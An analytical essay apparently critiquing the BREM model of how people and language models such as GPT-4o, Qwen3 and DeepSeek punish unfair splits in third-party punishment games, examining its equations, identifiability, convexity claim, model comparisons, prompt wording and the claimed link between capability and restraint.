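| GPT-4o | 603 | 1,397 (70%) |

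GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo punished about half as often as people did, and GPT-4o punished much more often than people. GPT-4o kept 600 yuan in the milder condition and 3 in the harsher one, so it punished in 40% of the milder rounds and 99.7% of the harsher ones.

In the harsher condition, GPT-4o accepted in only three of 1,000 decisions, so at least 47 of its 50 personas punished in every round. The personas made almost no difference there. Treating these decisions as coming from 50 independent participants would be a mistake, because they are closer to one participant repeating the same answer.

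### The original equations

BREM first calculates an observer's propensity to punish:

propensity = β₁ × belief × unfairness + β₂ × accumulated reward − 1

Belief measures how strongly the observer is committed to fairness, and the unfairness of the current split amplifies it. Accumulated reward is the money she has earned in earlier rounds. The constant −1 makes her somewhat reluctant to punish, and the researchers set it in advance instead of estimating it.

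The logistic choice rule then turns the propensity into a probability, with one addition:

probability of punishing = 1 / (1 + e^(−propensity / *T*))

*T* is a temperature, a number that controls how random the choices are. In the 2024 version it depends on the observer's emotions.

After each round, the belief changes. Lei and colleagues give the rule in the 2026 paper as

new belief = old belief + *η* × (choice − probability of punishing)

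where the choice is 1 if she punished and 0 if she accepted, and *η* sets how quickly beliefs change. Someone who punishes when the formula thought it unlikely becomes more committed to fairness, and someone who accepts becomes less so. The rationale is cognitive dissonance, which also drives the changing norms in Gavrilets's models.

Suppose an observer has accepted the first 15 splits and has therefore earned 15 yuan. In round 16 she sees a split with an unfairness of 0.7. Her belief is 1, and for the sake of illustration β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.1, *η* = 0.1 and *T* = 1. Her propensity to punish is

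1 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 0.7 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.2

and the logistic rule gives a probability of 0.77. If she accepts again, her belief falls by 0.1 × 0.77 to about 0.92. If she punishes, it rises by 0.1 × 0.23 to about 1.02.

The formula now predicts that this observer will punish, even though she has accepted 15 unfair splits in a row. In round 1, when she had no earnings, the same split would have given a propensity of −0.3 and a punishment probability of only 0.43. If she also accepts in round 16, the probability for another such split in round 17 rises slightly, to 0.78, because her additional yuan raises the reward term by more than her weaker belief lowers the belief term.

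The cause is the positive β₂, which makes an observer more willing to give up money the more she has already earned. Some people may well be like this, feeling they can afford to punish once they have some money. But in this formula a larger positive β₂ makes an observer more willing to sacrifice a reward, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect a "reward weight" to mean.

### Emotion as randomness

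The role of emotion is also strange, because raising the temperature moves every probability towards one half. With *T* = 2 instead of 1, the chance of punishing falls from 0.77 to 0.65 in round 16 but rises from 0.43 to 0.46 in round 1. So emotion can make an observer more erratic but not consistently more inclined to punish. The formula cannot represent the surely more familiar idea that anger at an unfair split leads people to punish it.

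The temperature also affects the weights. The emotion ratings run from −100 to 100, but a temperature has to be above zero, so the researcher needs a way to convert ratings into temperatures. An observer whose ratings convert to a temperature of 2 needs a propensity twice as large to produce the same choices as an observer with a temperature of 1. Differences in the fitted weights between people and language models could therefore come partly from how they filled in the emotion scales, as Hess and Train's warning about noise would suggest.

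### Belief as everything except reward

In the preprint, "belief" covers the social and economic motives that might lead a bystander to intervene. Just before introducing the term, the preprint cites Wu and colleagues, who needed seven motives besides self-interest to explain when people punish or help. BREM combines all such motives into a single number.

This is a very broad version of normative belief. An observer's number could be high because she thinks greed deserves punishment, because she dislikes being behind the first player, or because she wants the experimenter to think well of her. For a language model, it could be high because the prompt mentions fairness. The model of decision-making has no separate term for any of these possibilities, so the data can't distinguish them. If β₁ did turn out to have more influence than β₂, it would mean that all other motives together outweigh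 one kind of reward, which is much less surprising than the claim that convictions outweigh money.

The preprint also cites Rouault and colleagues, whose result does not support the claim about fairness. Their participants did give more weight to beliefs than to rewards, but those beliefs were credences about which slot machine paid out more often. The observer in the 3-yuan game has no such odds to estimate.

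### Why β₁ > β₂ is uninformative

The preprint doesn't report the fitted values of β₁ and β₂ or any confidence intervals. A reader can't tell how much larger β₁ was than β₂, whether it was larger for every person and model, or whether chance could explain the difference.

Even if the values were available, the comparison would fail because the two weights have different units. The reward term multiplies β₂ by a sum of yuan, which can reach 19 before the last round. The belief term multiplies β₁ by a belief, which has no particular scale, and by an unfairness that never exceeds 1. In round 16 of the example, β₁ was ten times as large as β₂, which would supposedly show that belief matters more, yet reward contributed 1.5 to the decision and belief contributed 0.7.

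The conclusion is the same if we compare how much each term varies over the whole game instead of looking at one round. With the same weights and a belief of 1, moving from the mildest listed split to the harshest raises the belief term by 0.4. Moving from no earnings to 19 yuan raises the reward term by 1.9, nearly five times as much. Counting the earnings in hundredths of a yuan would divide β₂ by 100 without changing any predictions.

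The size of β₁ is also arbitrary because belief is never measured directly. The prompt asks for emotions and a decision, but not how strongly the observer thinks that unfair splits should be punished. Only the product of β₁ and belief affects the predictions, so the model predicts the same choices for an observer with β₁ = 1, a starting belief of 1 and *η* = 0.1 as for one with β₁ = 0.05, a starting belief of 20 and *η* = 2. If β₂ is 0.1 for both, β₁ is ten times β₂ for the first observer and half of β₂ for the second. Researchers can fix the scale by assuming that beliefs start at 1, but then whether β₁ exceeds β₂ depends partly on that assumption.

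Finally, β₂ may be negative, which would mean that observers who have earned more are less likely to punish. In that case, β₁ > β₂ holds for any positive β₁, however strong the influence of reward. For example, a β₁ of 0.01 is greater than a β₂ of −5. Determining which consideration matters more would require comparing at least the absolute values of the coefficients.

### Past earnings and the price of punishing

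Even if someone solved all these problems of scale and found that accumulated reward had very little influence, that would not show that observers cared little about money, because β₂ does not measure how much they care about the money they give up by punishing.

Suppose an observer hates to part with even 1 yuan and feels the same about it in round 20 as in round 1. Her β₂ should be zero, because her past earnings make no difference to her choices. β₂ should also be zero for an observer who barely notices the loss of 1 yuan at any point in the game. Two people with very different attitudes to reward can therefore have the same β₂.

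They differ in how they would respond to a different price of punishing. The price was 1 yuan in every round, so the data can't show this difference. The data from the Zurich experiments couldn't either. Krupka and Weber could at least estimate a weight on money because their dictators chose among different amounts to keep.

Dividing β₁ × belief by β₂ converts the effect of unfairness into an equivalent amount of past earnings. With the illustrative weights, going from an even split to total greed increases her readiness to punish as much as an extra 10 yuan of past earnings would. The 10 yuan is not an amount she would pay, even though the ratio looks like an exchange rate.

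### What the constant does to the fit

Only the −1 in the formula could stand for the price. It seems natural to read it as the yuan that the observer gives up, with a weight that the researchers fixed at 1. In the 2026 paper, Lei and colleagues call the corresponding term a threshold cognitive cost. On either reading, its size was not estimated from the data.

Fixing the constant in BREM means assuming how often an observer punishes when belief and reward have no effect on her, which is 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. Fixing one coefficient in a choice model is often harmless because it only sets the scale for the others, but in BREM the temperature already sets the scale.

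GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo punished only 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, positive belief and reward terms can't reproduce this rate, because the predicted probability of punishing never falls below 27%. At least one term has to be negative, which would mean that the language model is committed to unfairness or that its past earnings make it less likely to punish. At a temperature of about 0.72, however, the predicted probability is 20% with both weights at zero. The estimated influence of belief and reward on these two models therefore depends heavily on how the researchers converted emotion ratings into temperatures.

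The formula also fits GPT-4o's choices poorly. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that GPT-4o's personas are all alike, the temperature is 1 and past earnings have no effect. For the formula to predict punishment in 99.7% of the harsher rounds, where unfairness averages about 0.64, β₁ × belief has to be about 10.6. The formula then predicts punishment in about 94% of the milder rounds, but GPT-4o punished in only 40% of them.

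BREM can account for the gap with either a strongly negative β₂ or a much weaker belief in the milder condition. A formula with an adjustable constant needs neither, because a constant of about −7.9 and a weight of about 21 on unfairness match both figures. In this description, GPT-4o tolerates some unfairness and reacts very strongly beyond a certain point. Two adjustable numbers can match any two figures, so the match is not evidence that this simpler description is right. But it shows that fixing the constant in advance can create an apparent effect of reward, or an apparent difference in belief, that the choices give no reason to assume.

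### Two records of the same choices

The observers determined their own accumulated reward, which is unusual for an experimental variable. Each acceptance added 1 yuan and each punishment added nothing, so an observer's earnings in yuan before round 16 equal the number of times she accepted in rounds 1 to 15. The formula treats this count of her own earlier decisions as an external incentive.

This makes it easy to find effects of reward that don't exist. Suppose one observer always accepts on principle and another always punishes on principle, and neither pays attention to her earnings. By round 11 the first has 10 yuan and the second has none. After the first round, their combined data would show acceptance whenever an observer has money and punishment whenever she has none, so fitting a single β₂ to both would produce a strongly negative value. Wilcox found the same kind of bias in repeated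 games, where pooling different people makes past payoffs look more important than they are.

Fitting each observer separately avoids that bias, but some others remain. For example, an observer might punish for ten rounds, then get bored and accept everything. Her earnings stay at zero until the end of round 11 and then climb to 9 yuan by the start of round 20. Her β₂ will be negative, as though earning money had made her punish less, even though she stopped because she got bored over time.

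Belief is also a tally of past choices. Under the update rule, an observer's belief after any number of rounds is

starting belief + *η* × (punishments so far − punishments the formula expected so far)

and her accumulated reward is

rounds so far − punishments so far

So the number of punishments appears in both quantities, with opposite signs. Each time she accepts instead of punishing, her reward ends up 1 yuan higher and her belief *η* lower. The model treats belief and reward as separate, opposing forces, but it calculates both from the same sequence of decisions. The data can still partly separate them, because unfairness multiplies belief and does not affect reward. But this requires unfairness to vary a good deal within the game, and it hardly varied in the milder condition's listed rounds.

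Lei and colleagues also trace how belief changes over the 20 rounds, which is the "evolution" in the model's name. Under the equation for belief, an observer's belief rises when she punishes more often than the formula predicts and falls when she punishes less often. If she punishes 14 times in a game where the formula predicted a total of 9, her belief ends up 0.5 higher with *η* = 0.1. In the harsher condition, GPT-4o punished almost every time, and the formula never predicts punishment with complete certainty, so with a positive *η* its belief almost had to rise.

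These movements may reflect a conviction that grows stronger with use, or a formula whose predictions started out poor, perhaps because of its fixed constant, and improved as the choices came in. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of belief that doesn't come from the choices. The study could have asked observers every few rounds how wrong they thought the split was, though Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found in a different setting that people's stated beliefs don't always match their actions.

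GPT-4o's behaviour in the harsher condition also provides almost no information for estimating β₂. At least 47 of its 50 personas never earned a single yuan, so their accumulated reward was zero in every round. Multiplying that reward by β₂ always gives zero, so values of 0.1, 100 and −100 fit those personas' choices equally well. The strongest apparent case of a language model putting principle before money is therefore practically no evidence about whether β₁ is greater than β₂.

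### The convexity proof

The preprint also argues mathematically that fitting BREM is a convex problem. Estimating the weights by maximum likelihood means finding the lowest point on a surface whose height is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. If the surface has several hollows, the computer may stop in the wrong one and return the wrong weights. A convex surface is shaped like a bowl, so any low point the computer finds is the lowest one.

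The standard way to prove convexity is to calculate the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the surface curves in each direction. The derivatives have to be with respect to the quantities the computer adjusts, here β₁ and β₂. The preprint's Hessian appears to use derivatives with respect to other variables. A surface can be bowl-shaped in one set of variables and not in another, so a Hessian in other variables doesn't prove convexity in β₁ and β₂.

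It is not hard to work out what the correct calculation gives when the beliefs are known in advance. Write *x* for belief × unfairness, *R* for accumulated reward and *P* for the predicted probability of punishing. The second derivatives are sums over all the rounds:

- for β₁ alone: Σ *P*(1 − *P*) × *x*² / *T*²
- for β₂ alone: Σ *P*(1 − *P*) × *R*² / *T*²
- for the two together: Σ *P*(1 − *P*) × *x* × *R* / *T*²

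The surface never curves downwards in any direction, so it is convex. This is the standard result for logistic regression, a statistical method that uses the same choice rule.

But in BREM the beliefs are not known in advance. The belief in round 2 depends on the probability that the formula gave in round 1, which depends on β₁ and β₂. As the computer changes these weights, the values of *x* change too. This adds terms to the second derivatives, some of which can be negative, so the ordinary proof no longer applies. The surface may still be bowl-shaped for many data sets, and a researcher can check by starting the search from many points and seeing whether it always ends in the same place.

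Even a correct proof of convexity would not have supported the claim that beliefs count for more than rewards. Convexity guarantees that the computer can find the best-fitting weights, but not that one weight is larger than the other, or even that there is only one best value. For GPT-4o in the harsher condition, *R* is zero almost everywhere, so the second derivative for β₂ is close to zero. A wide range of β₂ values therefore fit almost equally well, and the computer can stop at almost any of them.

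### What the choices do show

The punishment totals are more informative than the fitted weights. In each decision, the observer could pay 1 yuan to punish an unfair split, so the share of punishments directly measures how often the observer's other motives outweighed 1 yuan.

On this measure, people chose the money in 58% of rounds, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 80%. Only GPT-4o punished more often than it accepted. These results fit poorly with the claim that beliefs matter more than rewards to both people and language models. They don't establish the opposite, because the share depends on the price the researchers chose. People might have punished in most rounds if it had cost half a yuan, and almost never if it had cost 5 yuan.

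The people in the experiment gave up 833 yuan in total to punish players who had done nothing to them. This agrees with earlier evidence from Zurich and Beijing that many observers will pay a little for fairness. But the individual stakes were small, since no one could lose more than 20 yuan over the whole game.

There is stronger evidence that the severity of the unfairness matters, at least for GPT-4o. It punished in 40% of rounds when the first player kept two thirds of the money, and in nearly 100% in the harsher condition, where the first player kept around half a yuan more. Its personas also differed between the two conditions, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap because they had little effect within the harsher one.

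The models also differed greatly. GPT-4o punished about three and a half times as often as GPT-4 Turbo, although the same company made both and they received the same instructions and personas. People's punishment rate fell between the two. An average over the three models would describe none of them, so the results don't support general statements about how language models balance fairness against money.

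To measure that balance, an experimenter would need to vary the price of punishing from round to round, independently of how unfair the split is. Testing whether past earnings matter would require giving observers different sums at random before they start, so that some are richer for reasons unrelated to their earlier choices. Neither change is difficult, and Lei and colleagues made the first in their 2026 experiment.

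## The 2026 test with 1,017 people and ten language models

Lei and colleagues rewrote their paper for KDD 2026, a conference on data mining. The new version uses a different game and tests 1,017 people instead of 100, and ten language models from five developers instead of three from OpenAI. Its equations are simpler, and it compares them with a rival formula, which the 2024 preprint did not do.

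The rewrite fixes several faults of the 3-yuan game, most importantly by varying the price of punishing, but it still doesn't show that belief outweighs reward. Its comparisons also count against the idea behind BREM's name, that an observer's belief in fairness evolves as she plays.

### Sixty rounds at changing prices

Each observer played 60 rounds of the game with 30 points to divide, in which an observer who punishes gives up between 1 and 9 of her own 10 points. The paper's appendix describes three rounds that one of the language models' personas faced. The last two columns below give the difference between the two players' final payoffs.

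| Round | First player keeps | Second player gets | Price of punishing | Gap if accepted | Gap if punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 60 | 17 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 13 |

Round 2 is an even split, which none of the listed rounds of the 3-yuan game was.

People punished in 35% of rounds, GPT-5 in 33%, Gemini 3 Pro in 13% and Qwen3 Instruct in 83%. The four heaviest punishers all came from Chinese developers. They were the two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, and the two DeepSeek models. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* also found that DeepSeek-V3 punished most often and most consistently of the five models it tested, so at least that model's severity is probably not limited to one experiment.

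An observer who rarely punishes may still care a lot about fairness. The punished player loses everything, so punishing leaves the two players further apart than accepting does whenever the first player keeps fewer than 20 of the 30 points, as in all three of these rounds. An observer who wanted the two players to end up as equal as possible would accept every such split, even if punishing didn't use up any points. Gemini 3 Pro may have accepted so often to save its points, or because it put equality between the players above retribution. We can't tell which from the overall rate.

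Varying the price should help, because an observer who wants to keep her points will punish less as the price rises. People clearly did so in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which used almost the same game with prices from 0 to 9. A one-unit rise in price, on the scale of the paper's regression, multiplied people's odds of punishing by 0.45. The paper's main study also had 1,017 people and came from the same laboratory at Tsinghua University, so the two papers may well describe the same participants. If so, the data that Lei and colleagues used to fit BREM contain the price sensitivity that the model ought to explain.

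### The revised equations

The 2026 version of BREM calculates a propensity to punish and passes it through the logistic choice rule:

propensity = β₁ × belief × unfairness + β₂ × standardized accumulated reward − threshold

The threshold is a fixed constant, like the −1 in the 2024 version. After each round, belief changes by *η* times the difference between the observer's choice and the predicted probability of punishing.

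The 2024 preprint gave a more complicated update. It took the exponential of the old belief, added the learning rate times the same difference, and took the logarithm of the result, with a floor to keep the logarithm defined. Under that rule, a strong belief barely changes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a difference of 0.5, it raises a belief of 0 by 0.22 and a belief of 2 by only 0.03, while the new rule raises both by 0.25.

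The new rule is easier to follow, but it doesn't fix the scale of belief. The two observers with β₁ of 1 and 0.05 were one example, and the same is true in general. If we multiply an observer's starting belief and *η* by any positive number *k* and divide β₁ by *k*, the product of β₁ and belief stays the same in round 1, so the predicted probability does too. The update then gives exactly *k* times the old belief, so the predictions also stay the same in all later rounds.

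This rescaling was not exact under the old rule, because the rule treated strong and weak beliefs differently. But if beliefs changed little during the game, the rule would still have determined the scale only loosely.

Fixing the starting belief at a nonzero value sets the scale by assumption. If the belief starts at zero, it equals *η* times the sum of the differences so far. Only the product of β₁ and *η* then affects the observer's choices, so no amount of data could distinguish a large weight on a slow-moving belief from a small weight on a fast-moving one.

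Standardizing accumulated reward fixes only half of the comparison with belief, which still has no unit. The standardized reward is also hard to interpret, because every observer in this game earns something in every round. One who always accepts earns 10 points a round, and one who always punishes at an average price of 5 earns about 5. If Lei and colleagues standardized each observer's earnings separately, both records would become nearly the same rising straight line. β₂ would then mostly measure whether an observer punished more or less as the game went on, which could reflect boredom as easily as an interest in money.

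The 2026 paper does not report estimates of the weights β₁ and β₂, so it cannot support or refute the 2024 claim that β₁ is larger.

### The price that the equation leaves out

The printed equation for the propensity has no term for the current price of punishing. So two rounds with the same split get the same propensity whether punishing costs 1 point or 9, unless the observer's belief or past earnings changed between them. The code behind the results may include the price.

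Omitting the price makes the predictions worse, and the update rule then turns the prediction errors into changes of belief. Suppose an observer's conviction never changes and the value of punishing to her is again 2 × severity − 0.3 × price. When the split is 19 to 11, she punishes with probability 0.56 if the price is 1 and 0.10 if it is 9. A formula that leaves out the price must give both rounds about the same probability, say 0.33.

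When punishing takes many points, she will therefore punish less often than the formula predicts, and the update rule will lower her belief. With *η* = 0.1, ten such rounds in a row would lower it by about 0.2, and ten rounds in which punishing takes few points would raise it again by a similar amount. A researcher plotting her belief over the game would see her conviction weaken and recover, even though her real attitudes to fairness and to points stayed the same and only the number of points needed to punish changed.

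### A fixed dislike of inequality fits about as well

Lei and colleagues compared BREM with a static model of inequality aversion, in which an observer dislikes unequal payoffs to the same degree in every round. The static model had a better AIC than BREM for people (41.93 versus 43.39), and it also scored better for five of the ten language models.

These scores must be averages per observer, since guessing at random for 60 rounds would give an AIC of about 83. A difference of 1.46 is small for any one person, less than the penalty of 2 that AIC adds for one extra parameter. Summed over 1,017 people, it comes to nearly 1,500, which would be hard to explain by chance if most people contributed to it. But the average difference can also come from a minority whom BREM fits badly, while the models fit everyone else about equally well. Wu and colleagues found several quite different types of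 observer in a similar game, so a breakdown by person would be more informative than the average.

Part of the static model's advantage may come from accounting for the points an observer gives up, rather than from treating beliefs as fixed. Fehr and Schmidt's standard formula for inequality aversion includes this loss automatically, because giving up 6 points lowers the observer's own total and changes the gap between that total and the other players'. If Lei and colleagues used a formula of this kind, they compared a model that included the loss with one that, as printed, did not. BREM might do better with a term for the loss. For now, a reader has no reason to prefer BREM for describing people, and the result for the language models is an even split.

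### Removing the changing belief

A further test removes belief updating from BREM by setting *η* to zero, then refits the rest of the model. An observer's belief then never changes, so β₁ × belief becomes one fixed weight on the unfairness of the split, and the model reduces to an ordinary logistic regression on unfairness and past earnings.

This simpler formula had a lower AIC for people and for seven of the ten language models. Dropping *η* therefore lowered the log-likelihood for the average person by less than 1 over 60 decisions. The moving belief adds almost nothing to predictions of people's decisions.

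That result is awkward for a model meant to describe how belief evolves, but it doesn't prove that people's convictions stay fixed. A change of conviction would be hard to detect if the varying price kept pushing the model's calculated belief up and down for other reasons. Sixty rounds among strangers may also be too few to change anyone's sense of fairness. Gavrilets and colleagues fitted their models of changing norms to much longer experiments and asked participants directly about their norms.

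GPT-4.1 is the clear exception. Its AIC was 29.65 with updating and 42.84 without, so its behaviour changed systematically over the rounds. If *η* is the only parameter removed, updating raised the log-likelihood by about 7.6 per observer, making GPT-4.1's actual choices about 13% more probable under the formula on average.

The update rule can pick up such a change whatever its cause. When an observer punishes more often than predicted, the rule raises the probability that she will punish again, so it will fit any observer whose choices come in long runs. A human observer might produce such runs by becoming committed to a principle. But each language model in the study carried a memory of earlier rounds from one prompt to the next, and a system that predicts text may simply continue a pattern it finds there.

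One way to separate these explanations would be to give GPT-4.1 the same record of earlier decisions but describe them as another observer's. The record should have the same effect if the model was copying a pattern, and less effect if its own past choices had committed it to a principle.

### Removing the social preference

Removing the whole social preference, the term that contains belief and unfairness, reduced the formula's mean accuracy from 0.925 to 0.526. Accuracy is the share of choices that the formula predicts correctly.

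This is weaker evidence for belief than it first appears, because the stripped formula's accuracy for each agent is close to 1 minus that agent's punishment rate, which is what it would score by predicting acceptance in every round. The fixed threshold probably explains this. Without the social preference, the propensity starts below zero, and only past earnings can raise it enough for the formula to predict punishment.

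Always predicting acceptance is a poor baseline for an agent that usually punishes. The table compares it with an equally crude rule that accounts for how each agent tends to behave.

| Observers | Rounds punished | Accuracy if we always predict acceptance | Accuracy if we always predict the agent's more common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 87% | 87% |
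| Qwen3 Instruct | 83% | 17% | 83% |

For these four, the first rule averages 59% and the second about 76%. The difference comes entirely from Qwen3 Instruct. A formula with an adjustable constant but no information about the splits could predict Qwen3 Instruct's choices 83% of the time, because it would learn that the model nearly always punishes. Much of the fall to 0.526 therefore comes from the fixed threshold and is weak evidence of how much fairness matters.

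The full model's accuracy of 92.5% is well above 76%, so the social preference surely helps to predict choices. It contributes mostly the size of the unfairness. Without the whole term, the formula has no information about the current split and can't distinguish 19 to 11 from 15 to 15. Removing only the changes in belief, while keeping the unfairness, improved the AIC for people and most of the language models. Unsurprisingly, observers respond to how unfair a split is, but adding a belief that evolves improves the predictions for very few of them.

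This test also can't show that belief matters more than reward, because there is no matching figure for the loss from removing reward. Even that figure would be about past earnings, not the price of punishing.

### What the prompts told the language models

The 2026 personas contain much more information relevant to punishment than the 2024 personas, which had little. Lei and colleagues built each one from a participant's answers to questionnaires on depression, emotional reactivity, autistic traits and sensitivity to injustice, along with a measure of how the person shares resources. The injustice questionnaire includes statements such as "It bothers me when someone gets something they don't deserve."

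The appendix prints one persona in full, that of a 22-year-old man from Guangdong. According to the persona, his "personality type is prosocial", which suggests a tendency to put collective well-being and cooperation first. But his social orientation is "undifferentiated", with no clear preference for helping others over himself, and his sensitivity to injustice is below average (27, against 32.33). This description could support either punishing or not punishing. If a language model punishes, it might be because of a preference acquired in training, or it might be imitating a prosocial young man.

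The descriptions of the rounds are more of a problem. In round 1, the prompt includes the sentence "This is an unfair distribution" after the numbers. It describes the split as fair in round 2 and the unfairness as moderate in round 60. It also labels prices of 1 and 3 as low and 6 as high. An observer who saw only the numbers would have to judge whether keeping 19 of 30 points was unfair enough to matter, but the language model is given that judgment before it has to answer "accept" or "punish".

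Labels like these can change the shape of the results as well as the average. A preference based on the numbers should produce a slightly stronger reaction to 19 points than to 18. If the label changes from "moderate" to "unfair" somewhere between 17 and 19, a language model that follows the labels will show a sudden jump there. A researcher might mistake the jump for a property of the model's sense of fairness, when the wording of the prompt caused it.

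Rerunning the same rounds without the labels would show how much the labels matter. Swapping them, so that the prompt calls a split of 19 to 11 fair, would reveal even more. The line about being prosocial could be tested in the same way. These tests would be cheap because they need no human participants.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people and language models either to rate their emotions during this game or not to. Asking for the ratings made both people and models more likely to punish. The increase was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for people, and about the same for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people. The 2026 BREM paper also reports emotions and tested both DeepSeek models, so some of the gap between those two models and people may come from being asked about emotions.

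Lei and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Prompts, and their interaction with the models' built-in safety measures, may have biased the results. The study covered only third-party punishment, the observer had just two options, and the punishment was very severe. They did not examine cultural differences, partly because of the cost. They used the questionnaires only to create varied personas and did not analyse whether personality was related to behaviour. They also reported emotions without modelling how emotions lead to decisions, although emotion had controlled the randomness of choices in the 2024 equations.

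Without an analysis of personality, it is unclear how much independent data the study has. If the personas hardly influence a language model's choices, as with GPT-4o in the harsher version of the 3-yuan game, confidence intervals that treat every run as a separate participant will be much too narrow.

### Do more capable models punish less?

Lei and colleagues also claim that more capable language models show more restraint. They measured capability by each model's score on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The rank correlation between this score and the punishment rate was −0.56, and a quadratic curve through the ten points accounted for about half of the variation in punishment rates (*R*² = 0.51).

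With only ten models, neither the rank correlation nor the quadratic fit is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If capability and punishment were unrelated, a rank correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 9% of the time, and a quadratic curve would fit at least this well about 8% of the time. A quadratic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit ten points fairly easily.

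One of the ten capability scores also looks wrong. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same score as GPT-5, 26.32%. In Wizwand's *General Knowledge and Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) text-only*, a third-party table of results, GPT-5 has a similar score of 25.3%, but Sonnet 4.5 has only 14.7%. Such tables are not very authoritative, and a model's score can depend heavily on its settings. But if 14.7% is right, the rank correlation shrinks to about −0.37 and the *R*² to about 0.35. Results at least that strong would occur by chance 29% and 22% of the time, respectively.

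The paper may contain a second error of this kind. It calls one model DeepSeek-V3.2, but its appendix gives the identifier of a version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025. If the exam score comes from the later model and the punishment rate from the earlier one, the model's point is misplaced too.

The ten models come in pairs from five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba), so they are not independent cases either. The DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models had the four highest punishment rates. If punishment rates were unrelated to the developer, the chance of this would be 1 in 210. That suggests that developers matter, although nobody predicted this pattern. Models from the same company probably share training data and methods, which may affect both exam scores and how often the models punish. The apparent effect of capability could then be a difference between companies.

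Comparing the two models within each pair would remove that problem, but five pairs are too few. Even if the more capable model punished less in all five, a test that counts only the direction of each difference would give a p-value of 0.06.

It is also unclear why punishing less should count as an improvement. If capability made language models more like people, the most capable ones should punish in about 35% of rounds, as people do. GPT-5 comes very close to this rate, but Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest exam score of the ten, is 22 percentage points below it, about as far from people as a model that punished in 57% of rounds. "Restraint" could equally describe a system that carefully weighs unfairness against the price of punishing and one that ignores unfairness. Distinguishing between them would require checking which rounds a model punishes and whether it stops when the price goes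 up.

All ten models date from 2025, and Lei and colleagues say that their results apply to specific versions over a limited period. The best of the ten scored 37.7% on the text-only exam. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own benchmark tests, now gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5%, and Scale Labs' leaderboards include still newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Extending the curve to these models would be a mistake even if the trend were real, because a quadratic fitted to ten points can turn upwards or fall below zero soon after the last of them. Finding out how the newer models behave would require running the game again with them.

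## Other tests of language models that must pay for fairness or morality

If language models value fairness more than points, their behaviour in other experiments should also hardly change when they have to give up more to be fair. Some experiments find this, mostly in games where a model can punish somebody else's unfairness. But several of the same models usually chose misconduct when they could profit from it.

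In these studies "belief" is again normative, and "reward" means the payoff at stake in the current decision.

### Every split at every price

The experiment in *Outraged AI*, by Liu and colleagues, is better designed to measure sensitivity to price than either version of the BREM experiment. It combined six splits of 30 points, from 15:15 to 20:10, with ten prices for punishing, from 0 to 9 points. Each observer saw every combination once, so unfairness and price varied independently.

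The main study compared 1,017 people with four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a persona built from a different participant. Across the main study and follow-up experiments, 1,159 adults and 4,068 model agents made 796,100 decisions. The work is a preprint, and an earlier version, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, reported 429,980 responses from the same numbers of people and agents. Yu Lei is an author of both this study and the BREM papers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

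For people, the results give an exchange rate between unfairness and the price of punishing. A rise of one standard deviation in the second player's share (about 1.7 points) multiplied the odds of punishing by 0.37, and a rise of one standard deviation in price (about 2.9 points) multiplied them by 0.45. Each extra point the first player kept therefore offset about 2.1 points of price. People were about as likely to punish a 17:13 split at a price of 5 as a 16:14 split at a price of 3.

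No such rate describes the language models, because they didn't punish in proportion to unfairness. Their punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high through 20:10. Price also generally affected their choices less than it affected people's. At an average split and price, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times people's, GPT-3.5's about 35 times and DeepSeek-R1's about 45 times. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3 an odds ratio of only 8.4, but the coefficient beside it, 18.33, implies a ratio of about 90 million. Coefficients that large usually arise when choices follow a rule almost without exception.

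### Dividing the credit between emotion and price

After seeing each split, the observers rated their emotions on the same kind of scales as in the 3-yuan game. After unfair splits, all four models gave more negative ratings than people did, by 19 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 48 points (DeepSeek-R1).

To find out what drove the choices, Liu and colleagues trained a separate algorithm for each group to predict them from unfairness, price and the two emotion ratings. They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how far each input pushed a prediction towards or away from punishing, and rescaled them in every round so that their sizes added up to 1. They calculated each input's contribution by averaging its share over an observer's 60 rounds and multiplying that average by the correlation between the input and its share. A negative contribution from price means that higher prices discouraged punishment.

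| Observers | Version released | Contribution of emotion | Contribution of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 0.08 | +0.14 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models give emotion more weight than cost. The figures for emotion are hard to interpret, though, because a model's emotion rating depends largely on the split. If o3-mini reports strong displeasure at every uneven split, its rating and the split carry much the same information, and the algorithm must divide credit between them somewhat arbitrarily.

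Combining unfairness and emotion avoids this problem. Before the adjustment for direction, price accounted for 31% of the total influence on people's choices and 11% to 28% of that on the models'. The models therefore appear less sensitive to price, but for some the gap is much smaller than "emotion over cost" suggests. o3-mini's price contribution is four fifths of the human figure. GPT-3.5, however, punished more when punishing was more expensive, which neither a preference for fairness nor a preference for points would explain.

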